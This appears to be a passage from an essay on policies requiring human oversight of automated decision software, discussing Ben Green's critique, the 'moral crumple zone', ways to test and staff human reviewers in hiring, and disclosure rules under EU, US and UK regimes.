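Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, argues that policies requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some keep officials free to depart from the software's advice, and others require human involvement to be meaningful.

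His first objection rests on research suggesting that people who work with algorithms are bad at the job these policies give them. They often accept wrong recommendations and override correct ones. Evidence that developers approve coding agents' commands out of habit also supports this objection.

His second objection, which follows from the first, is that requiring human oversight can legitimise a system that an agency should have rejected. A public agency might hesitate to buy a flawed system that acted alone. The promise that an official will check each decision makes the purchase look safe, so the agency goes ahead. The flaws remain because the official doesn't catch them.

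Human review can also shift the blame to the reviewer. Suppose an applicant sues the retailer for discrimination. The software company says its instructions told recruiters to use their own judgment, and the retailer says a trained recruiter approved the rejection. But the recruiter had 30 seconds per application and no way to examine the score. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation and responsibility, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

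Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works, before adopting one. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it. The AI Act's assessment for public bodies is partly similar, but it requires a description of the oversight rather than evidence that it works.

### Making oversight work

Supporters of human oversight can accept most of Green's evidence and still reject the conclusion that requiring oversight is a mistake. The failures he describes often involve people with little time, information or power. The AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, and a regulator could interpret those words strictly. If the requirement were removed, some organisations would still buy flawed systems and use them without a human reviewer.

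This reply depends on testing. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that overseers should interpret outputs correctly, stay aware of their own tendency to overtrust the system, and override it when necessary. A checklist could establish that recruiters attended a course on these skills, but not that they have learned them. The retailer could test recruiters by giving 50 strong applications falsely low scores and mixing them into the ordinary queue. If recruiters overrode 40 of those scores, the oversight would be worth having, but if they overrode only five, the retailer would know that it was relying almost entirely on the software.

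Staffing is just as important. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each of 10,000 applications a year needs about 83 hours, while one who spends five minutes on each needs about 833, or roughly half a working year. A large retailer can afford this but may not want to pay for it, since the software was supposed to save that time.

The power to stop the system also depends on staffing. If a recruiter turns off the ranking in the middle of a hiring round, somebody has to read all the applications without it. If the retailer has dismissed the people who used to do this, recruiters will be afraid to turn the ranking off, even though they technically can. The retailer could test this by running one round a year without the software and seeing whether it can still fill its vacancies.

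Green's objection remains strong where nobody runs such tests. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one expert warns that many people treat oversight as a cure-all when it brings "a whole new box of problems". The disagreement is partly about how regulators will act. Someone who expects them to demand test results will see more value in required oversight than someone who expects them to accept a signed policy.

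### Who receives the information

A disclosure can go to a regulator, to the people affected or to the public, and each can use it differently. The table compares what the three sets of rules provide. Other laws, such as American rules on explaining a refusal of credit, may add to these.

| Rules | Regulator | Person affected | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU law, private employer | Reports of risks and incidents, and cooperation on request | Notice that the employer uses the system, and an explanation where the law grants one | The provider's entry in an EU database |
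| US bank guidance | Whatever examiners ask to see | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| UK register | No separate report | The public record | The public record |

A regulator can see trade secrets and compare many companies, but it has limited staff and may never look at this retailer. A rejected applicant has the strongest reason to look into the decision, but can't tell from one case whether the software treats older people worse. Journalists and researchers could find such a pattern if they had results for many applicants, but none of these rules requires the retailer to publish them. TikTok, by contrast, has to publish error rates for its moderation software.

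The EU database does not list every organisation that uses a registered AI system. Providers register their products and public authorities register their use of them, but private employers do not have to, so a rejected applicant could look up the software and not find the retailer's name. Providers that claim an exemption because their systems perform only minor tasks in a high-risk area must still register, although the amendments reduced the information they have to give, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

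### What the rules leave unsaid

None of these rules sets the score below which the retailer may reject someone without a person reading the application, a maximum error rate for recruiters, or a minimum time per case. These numbers largely determine how well oversight works. Suppose two retailers use the same software, which wrongly gives low scores to 500 suitable applicants at each company. One retailer's recruiters spend five minutes on every low-scoring application and recognise 400 of the 500 as suitable. The other's spend 30 seconds and recognise 50. Both retailers can truthfully report that trained staff with the authority to override the software reviewed every rejection.

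Legislators have a good reason not to put fixed numbers in the law. The AI Act covers exam marking, border control and credit as well as hiring, so five minutes could be far too long for one decision and far too short for another. A fixed maximum error rate would also be hard to enforce where nobody knows the right answer, as in hiring, where experienced recruiters often disagree about who is suitable.

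A rule could instead require each deployer to choose its own numbers, record its reasons and measure the results. The retailer would record the cut-off score, the average time recruiters spend on an application and the share of planted errors they catch. It would also audit a random sample of low-scoring applications. If recruiters read 300 without seeing the scores, at five minutes each, the audit would take 25 hours. If 500 of the 9,000 low-scoring applicants were suitable, the recruiters should find about 17 of them, giving an estimated total of between 270 and 730. That range is wide, but it would be enough to show the retailer, and a regulator who asked, that the software was turning away hundreds of suitable people.
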